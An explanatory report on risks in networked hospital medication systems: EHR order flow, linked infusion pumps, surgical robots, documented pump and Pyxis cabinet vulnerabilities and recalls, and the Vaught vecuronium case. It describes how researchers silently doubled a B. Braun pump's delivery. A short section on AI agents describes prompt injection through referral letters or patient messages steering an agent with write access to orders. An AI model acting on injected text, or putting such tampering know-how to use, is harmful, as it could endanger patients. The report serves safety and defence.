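# Software-controlled hospital systems: the risks of networked drug dispensing, surgical robots and AI agents that can act on them

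## How hospital software controls drugs and operations

Hospitals in rich countries order, store, dispense and infuse most drugs through networked software, and surgeons perform some operations through robots with computer-controlled arms. The central system is the electronic health record (EHR), in which staff write notes, read test results and place orders, which are instructions to give a named patient a drug, test or procedure. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* that the share of American hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024.

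Hospitals bought this software largely to prevent mistakes, because handwriting is easy to misread and people sometimes miscopy doses from one sheet to another. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes the ideal as a closed loop, a chain of linked systems in which nobody has to retype an instruction between the physician's decision and the patient receiving the drug. But a single entry can now pass through several systems before a person looks at it. It therefore matters a good deal who has write access, meaning permission to change data such as orders, doses and settings rather than only read them.

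### One drug, from order to vein

For example, nurses often give heparin, a drug that slows clotting, as a continuous drip. The safe dose range is narrow, because too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause a fatal bleed.

A physician opens an order form in the record and picks the drug, dose and route. The form offers the usual doses. An order set, a ready-made bundle of orders for an admission or a diagnosis, lets the physician place many orders at once. Decision-support software then compares the order with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. Physicians can override most of these warnings. An override is a user's decision to proceed despite an electronic warning or a missing approval. When there are too many warnings, overriding them becomes a habit. Helsinki University Hospital installed its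 current record system between 2018 and 2021, and Shermock and colleagues report alert fatigue among its staff and a rise in ordering errors, some of which the older system had probably hidden.

Suppose somebody types a patient's weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, so a 70 kg patient is recorded as weighing 154 kg. An order for 18 units of heparin per kilogram per hour then comes out at 2,772 units an hour instead of 1,260. The dose per kilogram still looks normal, so a check on that figure alone raises no warning.

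In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews each order next, before the drug leaves storage, checking the dose, route and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other drugs. Government-backed inspectors expect this review except in emergencies or when a physician is there to supervise the drug. It is probably the best chance to catch the error in the heparin order, since a pharmacist may remember the patient or look up an earlier weight. Helsinki has fewer clinical pharmacists on its wards. Shermock and colleagues report that pharmacists there mostly reviewed selected high-risk orders after the fact, so a nurse could give the drug before the review.

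Even in the United States, pharmacists do not review every drug order. Many electronic health record systems have autoverification, which approves orders that meet preset rules without a pharmacist's review. Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) found in *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* that 73.4% of responding hospitals used it, though only about a fifth of the 1,497 pharmacy directors in the sample replied. The figure also does not measure how many orders are approved this way.

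Once the order is approved, the nurse fetches the drug, usually from a dispensing cabinet, a locked, computerised drug store on the ward that opens for authorised users. Cabinets were the main way of distributing routine doses in 86.1% of the hospitals that responded to Schneider and colleagues. If the cabinet is linked to the patient's record, its software releases only drugs with an approved order for that patient. Staff can override this restriction for drugs that cannot wait, such as antidotes, but the drug is then released without a pharmacist's review. The cabinet's own data can also be wrong. If a technician loads the wrong strength of heparin into a drawer but enters the right one, the nurse has to catch the error by reading the label. Otherwise, a bag of twice the intended strength will deliver twice the dose at the same flow rate.

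At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the bag, and the record's software compares both with the order. *Medication administration errors* (2018), a primer on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that people usually think of errors at this stage as a failure in one of five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. Scanning is good at catching the wrong bag or the wrong patient. It would not catch the heparin dose in the example, because the software checks everything else against the order.

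The last machine is the infusion pump. Until the 1970s, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, nurses set the drip rate by hand and the fluid flowed by gravity; the first electric pumps delivered whatever rate the user entered, in millilitres per hour. A smart pump checks the programmed dose against the limits in its drug library, a list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits that the hospital loads onto the pump. The library often has separate limits for different groups of patients, such as newborns and adults. The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose after a warning, but cannot override a hard limit.

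A nurse who reaches a hard limit can either enter a permitted value or run the pump as a "basic infusion", outside the library and without its limits, according to *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals. The alert cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations. Even when the nurse uses the library, a per-kilogram limit won't block the heparin dose if the pump has the same wrong weight.

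### When the record programs the pump

In most hospitals with smart pumps, nurses have traditionally typed in the settings, and errors in decimal points, weights and units are common. Some hospitals have therefore connected the pumps to the patient record system. The nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump, and the record system sends the ordered rate and concentration to the pump. The nurse checks the screen and starts the infusion. The pump then sends data on what it is delivering back to the record. *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* quotes a medicines-policy manager at an American hospital, who said that for heparin the nurse now only had to "click and say, yes, I accept".

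This link in effect gives the record write access to the pump, with one person in between. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 88% of American hospitals had smart pumps by 2020 and between 9% and 15% had linked them to the record. Those numbers are old, and the share of hospitals with linked pumps may well have grown.

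Linked infusion pumps probably make patients somewhat safer, though the evidence is weaker than their advocates suggest. The Joint Commission's alert cites a 2013 study in which ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, judged that linked pumps could have averted 75% of reported infusion problems. Measured results are more modest. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, observed 350 infusions at three San Diego hospitals before the pumps were linked and 367 about a year later. Administration errors fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, a difference that chance could explain. Errors with high-risk drugs such as heparin and insulin fell more clearly, from 12.8 to 6.8.

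After the change, Skog and colleagues found ten infusions running at the wrong rate, and the record had programmed five of them. Staff bypassed the drug library in 17 cases, all involving manual programming.

The pump manufacturer BD funded that study, and its employees wrote the 2025 review, which found no study that had measured actual injuries to patients. An independent review by Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, rated all five studies it included at serious risk of bias, mainly because each compared a hospital with its own past and had no control group. A benefit is plausible because a link removes typing errors at the pump. But the link also transmits a wrong order unchanged, and the nurse who would once have typed 2,772, and perhaps questioned it, now sees the figure already filled in.

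### Robot-assisted surgery

The machines usually called surgical robots do not operate by themselves. *Robotic Surgery*, an article written from the anaesthetist's point of view, describes today's systems as computer-enhanced telemanipulators, or remote-controlled tools with a computer between the surgeon and the instruments. The best-known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical.

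The surgeon sits at a console, views a three-dimensional image of the inside of the patient's body and moves two hand controllers. A control computer converts those movements into commands for the motors. A cart beside the patient has mechanical arms, one holding the camera and the others the instruments. Another cart carries the light source, the imaging hardware and usually a screen for the assistants. The surgeon switches functions with pedals. *Robotic Surgery in Otolaryngology and Head and Neck Surgery* describes one that disconnects the hand controllers from the arms, so that the surgeon can reposition both hands without moving the instruments.

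The surgeon decides which movement to make, and the software adjusts it before the tool carries it out. *Robot-Assisted Orbital Fat Decompression Surgery* describes an operation to remove fat from behind the eye in which the computer filtered out hand tremor and scaled movements down by three to one, so that three centimetres of hand movement became one centimetre at the tip of the tool. If someone had set the scale to one to one, the tip would have gone three times as far as the surgeon intended. The surgeon and the assistants at the table would see that at once, whereas staff rarely notice drug errors so quickly. But a blade can injure the patient before anyone reacts.

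Usually, cables carry the surgeon's commands across the operating room, while the manufacturer uses the hospital network for remote diagnostics and software updates, and staff use it to transfer video. In telesurgery, the surgeon is in another building or country and the network carries the commands, so a delay or dropped connection directly affects the operation. The idea is older than commercial surgical robots, since the US Department of Defense wanted surgeons to be able to treat bleeding soldiers from a safe distance. *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* describes the da Vinci Research Kit, an open research platform that combines the arms and console of the first-generation robot with control electronics and software that researchers can alter.

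### Mistakes, faults and attacks

Harm in these systems can start in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

When an authorised user enters the weight in pounds by mistake, the software works as designed and carries out a wrong instruction. Better screens help, as do second checks and enough staff to make them.

A software fault is a failure of the program itself, not a user error. AHRQ PSNet lists common order-entry problems, including orders that failed to reach the right place of care and duplicate orders that the system did not detect. If a software fault causes such a problem, it may recur for every patient and on every device running the same version until the manufacturer corrects the fault.

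An attack is a deliberate attempt to do something the hospital has not permitted. NCCoE's *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations*, guidance from a US government cybersecurity centre, lists weak access controls and unpatched devices among a typical hospital's vulnerabilities. An intruder might change what a pump does or use it to reach more important systems. Manufacturers and government agencies describe security flaws and their remedies in public notices called advisories. Most advisories include a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10, which rates how serious the flaw is for a computer system. The score does not measure harm to patients, and a flaw with a high score may be in a device that could hardly hurt anyone.

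The categories overlap, since many attacks exploit a software fault, but it helps to treat them separately because evidence about one does not carry over to another. Dose limits work against accidents partly because accidental values are often extreme, as when a misplaced decimal point gives ten times the intended dose. An attacker can choose a harmful dose that looks plausible and decide when to give it. A pump with a good record of catching typing errors may therefore be poorly protected against deliberate misuse.

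When a hospital's computer systems stop working, the failure is obvious, and staff switch to paper until the systems are restored. The dangers during this downtime are delays and the loss of allergy warnings, barcode checks and patient histories. Hospitals can rehearse for such outages. The Joint Commission advises written procedures for when infusion pumps lose their wireless connection, and a pump that is already delivering an infusion will generally continue on its existing settings.

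Unlike an outage, silent alteration of data gives staff no clear signal. If a dose limit or a recorded weight has changed and the screens look normal, staff carry on as usual, and the first sign of trouble may be a patient's unexplained bleeding. Backups are of limited use when nobody knows which day the data changed. A hospital that suspects tampering may have to disconnect the system, causing the downtime it has tried to avoid, but if it stays online it may keep using altered data.

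### AI agents and write access

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. In a hospital, it might read a patient's notes, look up the latest blood result and draft a change to the heparin order. It can reach the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface that outside software uses to read and write health records. With read access alone, the worst it can do directly is produce a bad summary or disclose something private. A bad summary is dangerous because a hurried physician may believe it, but the physician still has to act on it and may notice the error first. With write access, the agent's output can itself be the order. If the hospital also uses autoverification and linked pumps,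 the first person to look at that order may be the nurse who presses "accept". A nurse can stop the pump and a physician can give an antidote to heparin, but neither can remove the drug already infused.

An agent's failures are also hard to classify as mistakes, faults or attacks. It can misread a chart, as a tired resident might, while using permissions that the hospital gave it. Because it is software, the same weakness may appear on every ward at once. Agents also give attackers a new method, prompt injection, which is the placing of text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A referral letter or a patient's message could contain such text. Hospitals that want to use agents therefore need assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because good evidence that an agent summarises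 notes accurately does very little to show whether it should be able to change a heparin dose.

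## Infusion pumps whose doses could be changed over the network

The infusion pump is the last machine between an order and the patient's vein, so no later electronic check will catch a changed setting. Since 2015, security researchers have shown that someone with access to a hospital's network could change the settings on more than one model of pump.

The first pumps to attract wide attention were made by Hospira, an American manufacturer. A researcher found that some of them accepted a new drug library without checking who had sent it. Anyone on the hospital's network could therefore raise the dose limits, but not change the dose itself, according to HealthExec's *Drug infusion pumps susceptible to hacking*. A patient would be harmed only if someone then entered too high a dose.

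In the summer of 2015, Hospira and the independent researcher Billy Rios confirmed that an unauthorised user could reach the company's Symbiq pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) urged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as they could. It was the first time the agency had advised against using a device for security reasons. The FDA knew of no harmed patient and no unauthorised access at a hospital. MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* points out that Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq, so the advice probably cost the company little. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the FDA would do about a pump that hospitals could not easily replace.

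US authorities later published advisories on pumps from Smiths Medical, Baxter and Fresenius Kabi. The fullest public record, which includes the manufacturer's own estimate of the risk, is for a pump from the German company B. Braun.

### Five flaws in the B. Braun system

In 2021 the security company McAfee Enterprise, working with the medical-security firm Culinda, examined B. Braun's Infusomat Space pump and the SpaceStation, a dock that holds up to four pumps. *McAfee Enterprise ATR Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Globally Used B. Braun Infusion Pump* (McKee and Laulheret, 2021) describes five flaws. The software dated from 2017, and the researchers confirmed with industry partners that hospitals still used that model.

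The pump has its own small operating system, which is not on the network. The dock contains a networked communications module that sends drug libraries and settings to the pump over an internal line. In older versions, only trusted equipment, such as a technician's maintenance computer, used that line. B. Braun later built the module into the dock, and eventually into a battery pack with Wi-Fi. A computer on the hospital network could then do what had once required a technician at the pump, and the pump still accepted whatever it received over the line.

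*B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the flaws by type.

| Type of flaw | What it allowed | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | A person with no password could run commands on the communications module | 6.8 |
| Unrestricted file upload | A person could place files on the module and overwrite important ones | 6.5 |
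| Missing authentication | An unknown sender could reconfigure the device | 6.8 |
| Unencrypted transmission | A person with access to network traffic could read the pump's internal values | 5.9 |
| Insufficient verification of data authenticity | False data could take the place of genuine data | 9.0 |

The flaw with the highest score also matters most to patients. B. Braun's engineers had protected the pump's data with checksums. A checksum is a number calculated from a piece of data and stored beside it. If the data changes by accident, the number no longer matches and the pump detects the error. But anyone who changes the data on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would have prevented this, because making a valid one requires a secret key. McKee and Laulheret found careful engineering against accidents throughout the pump, including a second processor that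 monitors the first, but much less protection against deliberate tampering.

The input flaw came from an open-source component. The component's maintainers had fixed it in 2015 without labelling the fix as a security matter, and B. Braun had never adopted the corrected version.

### A value that the dose limits never see

McKee and Laulheret first planned to alter the drug library, but dropped the idea because the altered entries would appear on the pump's screen, where nurses compare the drug and rate with the order. They turned instead to the internal values that describe the tubing. The pump works by squeezing the tube, and one stored value is the volume of fluid that each squeeze pushes towards the patient. When the researchers halved that value, the pump ran twice as fast to reach the programmed rate, so it delivered double the dose while still displaying the correct one.

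Dose limits do not help here, as the following example shows. Suppose a hospital's library has a soft limit for heparin of 25 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 30 (invented figures, since hospitals set their own). The order is again for 18 units per kilogram per hour, or 1,260 units an hour for a 70 kg patient. The bag contains 100 units per millilitre, so the correct rate is 12.6 ml an hour.

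Typing 81 instead of 18 exceeds the hard limit, and typing 28 exceeds the soft limit. But if the physician ordered 12 and the nurse types 21, the dose is within both limits, and the patient gets 75% more heparin than ordered. The limits check only whether a dose is plausible for patients in general, which is a much weaker test than whether it is right for this patient.

Now suppose that the nurse types 18 correctly but somebody has changed the tubing value. If each squeeze actually moves 0.1 ml, the pump needs 126 squeezes an hour. With a stored value of 0.05 ml, the software calculates that it needs 252, so the patient receives 25.2 ml an hour. That is 2,520 units, or 36 per kilogram, which is well above the hard limit. The software does not detect the overdose because it compares the limit with the programmed 18. If the pump is linked to the patient record, it would presumably report the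 programmed rate there too.

Staff could still notice the overdose without relying on the software. A 250 ml bag that should last almost twenty hours would be empty in ten. Nurses can also count the drops, though McKee and Laulheret warn that a halved or doubled speed may not be obvious. With heparin, staff take blood samples to measure clotting and adjust the rate to the result, so they might correct much of the overdose without learning its cause. A patient on an opioid drip has no such routine blood test, and the first sign of an overdose may be slow breathing.

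Dose limits can also be wrong without an attacker. In late 2025 ICU Medical, another pump manufacturer, recalled library software that stored concentration limits to one decimal place instead of three, according to *FDA recall Z-0966-2026* (2025). A pharmacist who wanted a limit of 0.125 would have had to use 0.1 or 0.2. *FDA recall Z-1120-2026* covers an ICU Medical pump on which a hard-limit message could wrongly stop staff from programming a flush of the line.

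### What an attacker needed, and what B. Braun disputed

An attacker had to be on the hospital's internal network, since hospitals are very unlikely to connect a pump directly to the internet. The pump also had to be idle or in standby, because it ignores requests to change its library or settings while it is delivering a drug. The altered dose would go to whichever patient was next connected to the pump, so it would be hard to harm a particular person this way.

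McKee and Laulheret thought these conditions were easy to meet because hospitals are open to the public and every pump is idle at some point. They also wrote that the project had taken two senior researchers "a significant amount of time", which is some evidence that an attack would be difficult to develop.

The researchers had reported their first findings to B. Braun in January 2021, and in May the company told customers about the flaws and how to reduce the risk. By August, its latest software had blocked the entry point the researchers had used. McKee, Povolny and Laulheret (2021) objected in *Overmedicated* that an attacker who found another way in could still carry out the rest of the attack. The updated CISA advisory lists newer software for the dock and battery packs that addresses the reported flaws, and repeats B. Braun's advice to keep pumps on a separate part of the network, behind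 a firewall. The FDA seems to have been left out at first. When CyberScoop's *Researchers show how to tamper with medication in popular infusion pumps* appeared in August, an agency spokesperson said that nobody had informed the FDA of the disclosure.

B. Braun did not deny the flaws, but it told CyberScoop that it strongly disagreed with McAfee's description of the attack as a "realistic scenario", and that the flaws affected "a small number of devices" with older software. McKee and colleagues wrote that hospitals still used the vulnerable versions widely. B. Braun gave CyberScoop no estimate of the number of affected pumps, and the researchers published none.

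In an open letter in November, B. Braun (2021) began its risk calculation by multiplying three probabilities: one in ten that an attack on a hospital succeeds, one in fifty that the intruder identifies the flaw, and one in ten that the intruder finds a pump open to attack. The product is one in 5,000, which the company doubled to one in 2,500 because McAfee's publication had made the attacker's work easier. It then took a rating of how easy the flaw was to exploit, 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and lowered it by three steps. That put the risk in the lowest class, under one in a million per year. The company assumed that any harm would be serious injury or death, since the attacker would intend it, but still rated the risk as acceptable.

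The letter's argument is weak, though its conclusion may be right. It gives no source for any of the three probabilities. A rating of 4 for ease of attack also can't simply be converted into a yearly rate, because it doesn't measure how often people attempt an attack. And the method suits random faults, whereas an intruder who has taken over one dock can reach up to four pumps and use what they learned to repeat the attack elsewhere.

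### Why old software stays in use

Hospital staff still have to install updates, whatever the law requires of manufacturers. McKee and Laulheret explain that hospitals often need to take pumps out of use to update them, then test and recalibrate them. Many pumps therefore run software that is several years old.

Measurements of the problem are rough. In 2022 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a survey of known flaws in about 200,000 pumps on hospital networks. B. Braun (2022) replied that none of the flaws affected the products it listed. Such a survey can show how many pumps have a known flaw, but not how many would let a stranger change a dose. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives more recent figures for hospital equipment of every kind, reporting that 53% has critical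 flaws and that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply a critical update. Those figures come from the announcement of a government-funded project to speed up patching, so Siemens Healthineers had a reason to choose alarming ones.

Clinical staff also put off updates because they fear the effect on their work. Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump shows that the fear is reasonable. Software versions 5.10.1 and earlier had faults that could interrupt treatment, and MedTech Dive reported that the recall was tied to two serious injuries by November 2025. Hospitals were to fix the faults by installing version 5.10.2, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*. On April 30, 2026, the company wrote to its customers again because that version had introduced a new fault. A pump could assess its battery's health incorrectly and set off an alarm that shut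 it down within five minutes unless somebody plugged it in. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries from this, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice, but hospitals were to keep every affected pump plugged in until the next update, even when moving patients.

Delaying an infusion pump update leaves a hospital with a small risk of attack, but installing it quickly risks introducing new faults. So far, there are more documented cases of faults caused by updates than of attacks.

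### Has a hacked pump ever hurt a patient?

If hacking includes any unauthorised use of a pump, it has harmed patients even without a network. *Life-threatening opioid overdose* (Imhof, Krall and Gombotz, 2012) describes two patients whose pumps let them give themselves measured doses of a painkiller after surgery. PIN codes protected the settings, but they were easy to find on the internet and the hospital could not change them. Both patients used a code to take far more opioid than prescribed. One developed withdrawal symptoms after a change of treatment and needed intensive care.

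There is no public record of a network attack on the best-known pumps. The FDA knew of no harm from the Symbiq. B. Braun had received no reports that anyone had exploited the flaws in its pumps, and CISA knew of no publicly available attack software aimed at them. Research since then has been confined to the laboratory. In 2025 Lu and colleagues altered the delivery of an open-source syringe pump with a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a device with traffic, according to IVTeam's *Infusion pump cybersecurity issues*. Warnings have nevertheless become stronger. In November 2026 *Nie tylko kradzież danych. Hakerzy mogą zmienić dawkę leku lub wyłączyć alarm*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reported that experts were asking when, rather than whether, such an attack would end in tragedy. It also noted that the attacks on Polish hospitals had so far leaked data.

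Ordinary defects have a much worse record. Baxter's Novum IQ pump could deliver too little after a nurse raised the flow rate, and the company had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths by June 27, 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA alerts of Baxter infusion pump issue* (2025). Some units of the Infusomat Space, the pump that McAfee attacked, sounded an alarm for a blockage that did not exist and stopped delivering the drug. B. Braun wrote to customers about this fault in August 2024, and the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice on it records one injury and one death. By May 6, 2026, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries from Ivenix pumps whose touchscreens malfunctioned after a fall, according to a separate FDA *Infusion Pump Correction* notice. 24x7 also reports two serious injuries from dropped Alaris pumps, made by BD, as of September 2025.

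These are the manufacturers' counts of reports connected with a defect, and a report does not prove that the pump caused the injury. Even so, the contrast supports those who think the threat is overstated. Attackers' motives also support this view, because most attackers want money and can get it by locking a hospital's computers, which takes less specialised knowledge than altering a pump. McKee and Laulheret themselves considered ransomware the more likely threat for the time being.

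The opposing argument is that nobody would recognise a tampered pump. McKee and colleagues point out that an altered dose could look like a malfunction, and that staff might notice it only after the patient had received a substantial amount of the drug.

Staff can easily miss an error of this size, as BD's Alaris pumps show. In 2025 BD found that some of its tubing sets made the pumps less accurate than the manual stated, especially at very low flow rates. According to the FDA's *Update on Alert*, a first dose of less than 1 ml could be up to 102.4% too large with certain filters. The manual gave a maximum of 49.8%. This is about the same doubling that McKee and Laulheret produced, but it affects one small dose, not a whole infusion. Such doses are most common in newborns and critically ill patients. Further tests showed that performance was sometimes even worse. In October 2026 the FDA warned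 that users might not recognise the pump as the cause when a patient's condition changed, according to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026). As of August 19, 2026, BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem. There may have been none, or nobody may have connected them with the tubing.

Another BD fault resembles an attack even more closely. When the software linking Alaris pumps to patient records ran slowly, old programming requests could pile up and arrive late, showing the nurse a rate or dose that no longer matched the current infusion. A nurse at the bedside could not have told such a request from one sent by an intruder, and a nurse who accepted it would have given the wrong treatment. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* notice, which followed a February 2025 letter from BD, records no injuries.

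The lack of reported cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has tampered with pumps on a large scale. An intruder who altered hundreds of pumps would probably cause a cluster of overdoses with nothing in common but the equipment, and hospitals and manufacturers do find such patterns, as the recalls show. The lack of reports is poor evidence against tampering with a single pump used on a very sick patient, whose death would have several more obvious explanations. To establish whether a pump had been altered, an engineer would have to measure its actual flow and compare its stored settings with the manufacturer's values before anyone reset it or returned it to the ward.

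## Dispensing cabinets: security flaws and the override function

An infusion pump delivers whatever drug a nurse connects to it, and on most American wards the nurse takes that drug from a dispensing cabinet. The best-known are Pyxis, made by the pump manufacturer BD, and those of its competitor Omnicell. A cabinet only unlocks drawers, but in a room without barcode scanners it is the last machine that can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug.

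### Who can open which drawer

A nurse logs in to the cabinet, sometimes with a fingerprint, and selects a patient and one of that patient's approved drugs. The cabinet unlocks the drawer or pocket that holds the drug, and the software records who took what and when.

Hospitals choose which drugs staff can take by override, and can vary the list by user and cabinet, according to *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* (2019) by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). ISMP, an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, wants hospitals to limit overrides to cases in which waiting for a pharmacist would seriously harm the patient, such as when the patient needs an antidote, another life-saving drug or relief from acute pain.

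Some of the drugs that hospital staff need in a hurry are among the most lethal they stock. A patient who can't breathe may need a tube in the windpipe within minutes, and physicians often first give a neuromuscular blocker, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Without a ventilator, a patient who receives one suffocates while still conscious. An intensive care unit may therefore need a cabinet that releases the drug in seconds, before any pharmacist has looked at the order.

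A hospital can also put a Pyxis cabinet into "critical override" mode, which gives users access to everything in it, and staff can open drawers with metal keys if the computer fails. Hospitals need both options for emergencies, but both bypass the pharmacist's check.

### The Pyxis advisories, 2014 to 2022

US authorities published at least seven security advisories on Pyxis equipment in these years. Some covered drug cabinets such as the MedStation, and others covered the SupplyStation, a similar cabinet for medical supplies. The table shows the five that reveal most about access.

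| Date | Cabinets affected | Flaw | What it exposed | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Supply | Fixed service password | Administrator control of the cabinet's computer | 9.7 (older version of the scale) |
| 2016 | Supply, on old versions of Windows | 1,418 known flaws in outside software | Remote control of the cabinet's computer | 7.0 or higher for 715 of them |
| 2019 | Drug | Expired accounts still worked | Patient data and drugs | 7.6 |
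| March 2022 | Drug and supply | Fixed passwords | Patient data | 7.0 |
| May 2022 | Drug and supply | Default passwords, some shared between products | Patient data | 8.8 |

Billy Rios, who later worked on the Symbiq pump, found the 2014 flaws. A second fixed password, for an ordinary account, gave control of the supply cabinet's locks, according to CISA's *CareFusion Pyxis SupplyStation System Vulnerabilities* (2014). CareFusion, which made Pyxis before BD bought the company, added an extra login code that differed for each user and changed often, and installed this fix for customers with a current remote-support agreement. The fix for a third fixed password, for the database, had to wait for a later version because an attacker could use that password only from the cabinet itself.

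For the 2016 advisory, Rios and another researcher, Mike Ahmadi, obtained a SupplyStation from a reseller of old hospital equipment. They ran a tool that identifies software components and found known flaws in seven third-party products, including Windows XP and an old antivirus program. CISA's *CareFusion Pyxis SupplyStation System Vulnerabilities* gives a total of 1,418 flaws. The software dated from about April 2010, so the total mostly reflects how long it had gone without updates, not how many ways there were to open a drawer. But programs that exploited such flaws were publicly available, and CareFusion issued no patch because it no longer supported those versions. It advised hospitals to upgrade, or at least to isolate the cabinets from other networks. BD's *Pyxis SupplyStation upgrade considerations* repeats the figure for owners of the old models.

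The 2019 flaw meant that an expired account could still open a drug cabinet with its old permissions if the hospital let staff log in with their ordinary network accounts. A nurse who had left the hospital could in principle have gone on taking drugs from the cabinet. BD called this login arrangement uncommon and advised against it, according to CISA's *BD Pyxis (Update A)* (2019). The company had reproduced the fault earlier that year but later could not do so again, which leaves some doubt about how many hospitals it affected. The following year's notice described a flaw that could let people with physical access to a drug cabinet view or change sensitive data, MedTech Dive reported.

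BD itself reported both 2022 flaws. Only BD used the passwords described in CISA's *BD Pyxis* (2022), and an attacker could not exploit them remotely. The default passwords in CISA's *BD Pyxis*, published in May, were more exposed, but BD told MedTech Dive (2022) that an intruder would still have to learn the password, get into the hospital's network and then reach the individual cabinet or server. CISA named only the exposure of sensitive information as a consequence, but it assumed in its scoring that an intruder could also alter or disable the software.

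These flaws are less dangerous to patients than the ones in infusion pumps. An altered pump setting changes the dose with no further action, whereas someone has to walk up to a cabinet and take the drug. CISA made the same point in 2014 about the supplies in the SupplyStation. The most likely crime is therefore theft, probably of opioids. An intruder who changed the cabinet's records might mislead a nurse, but the nurse could still read the label and, in most places, scan a barcode. The metal keys let staff reach drugs when the computer fails, but they don't stop a thief who has a working password.

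### When the drawers stay shut

Recent recalls of Pyxis equipment mostly concern faults that could keep staff out. In May 2025, BD told hospitals that a Microsoft update could lock users out of the dispensing software on cabinets that had the wrong setting after an installation or upgrade. To prevent lockouts, BD switched off automatic security updates on the affected machines until it could correct the setting, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis Products* (2025), which covers 6,332 devices. On the same day, BD began another recall because some Pyxis devices had been installed without the required antivirus software. ItsRecalled's *CareFusion 303, Inc. recalls BD Pyxis* (2025) explains that the FDA puts such faults in the middle of its three recall classes, where the chance of serious harm is remote.

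In November 2025, an update to the drawers could give two pockets the same electronic address, causing the drawer to fail. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis Medstation* (2025) covers 53,669 devices. BD advised hospitals to keep a second supply of life-sustaining drugs nearby and emergency drugs outside the cabinets, precautions that matter most during a long downtime. BD had already begun strengthening its instructions on power, network and hardware failures in a notice covering 193,067 devices, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis* (2025).

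In December 2025 BD reported that its central server could be slow to pass new patients and orders to the cabinets. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis ES Server* (2026) covers 2,079 systems and lists critical override mode, which makes every drawer available, as one of the workarounds. Even without that mode, a nurse who knows a physician has ordered a drug but can't see it on the screen has a good reason to use the ordinary override. Manufacturers are also selling more centralised products. Omnicell (2025) announced Titan XT, a dispensing system designed for whole health systems. Central management should make updates easier, but it also means that a single fault can affect more wards.

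A cabinet can also open the wrong pocket. BD recalled 218 units of one model for this fault in November 2024, according to RecallCheck's *BD Pyxis CII Safe ES, REF* (2024). Whoever removes the drug then has to notice from the label that it is the wrong one.

### A search for "VE"

On December 24, 2017, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville admitted Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old woman with a brain bleed. Two days later she was stable enough for her physician to order a transfer out of intensive care, and staff took her to radiology for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. The physician ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam, at 2:47 p.m. A pharmacist approved the order at 2:49, after which the drug was available in the cabinet under Murphey's name.

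ISMP reconstructed what happened next from a federal inspection report. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was covering odd jobs for the unit while training a new colleague, went to fetch the drug, opened Murphey's profile and typed "VE". Nothing came up, because the cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed a setting, and the generic name begins with "MI". Vaught switched to override and typed "VE" again. The first result was vecuronium, a neuromuscular blocker. The screen displayed a warning in a red box that the drug should be for an urgent order, and Vaught took the vial at 2:59.

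Midazolam for injection is a liquid, but this vial contained a powder. Vaught turned it round to read the mixing instructions but did not read the name on the front, and she missed or misunderstood the warning "paralyzing agent" on the cap. A barcode scan at the bedside would have shown that the vial did not match the order, but the hospital had not yet brought scanners to radiology.

Vaught gave the injection and left for another task. Technicians could see on a camera that Murphey's eyes were closed, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. About half an hour after Vaught had taken the vial, a hospital transporter found Murphey unresponsive. A team restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died the next day after staff withdrew life support.

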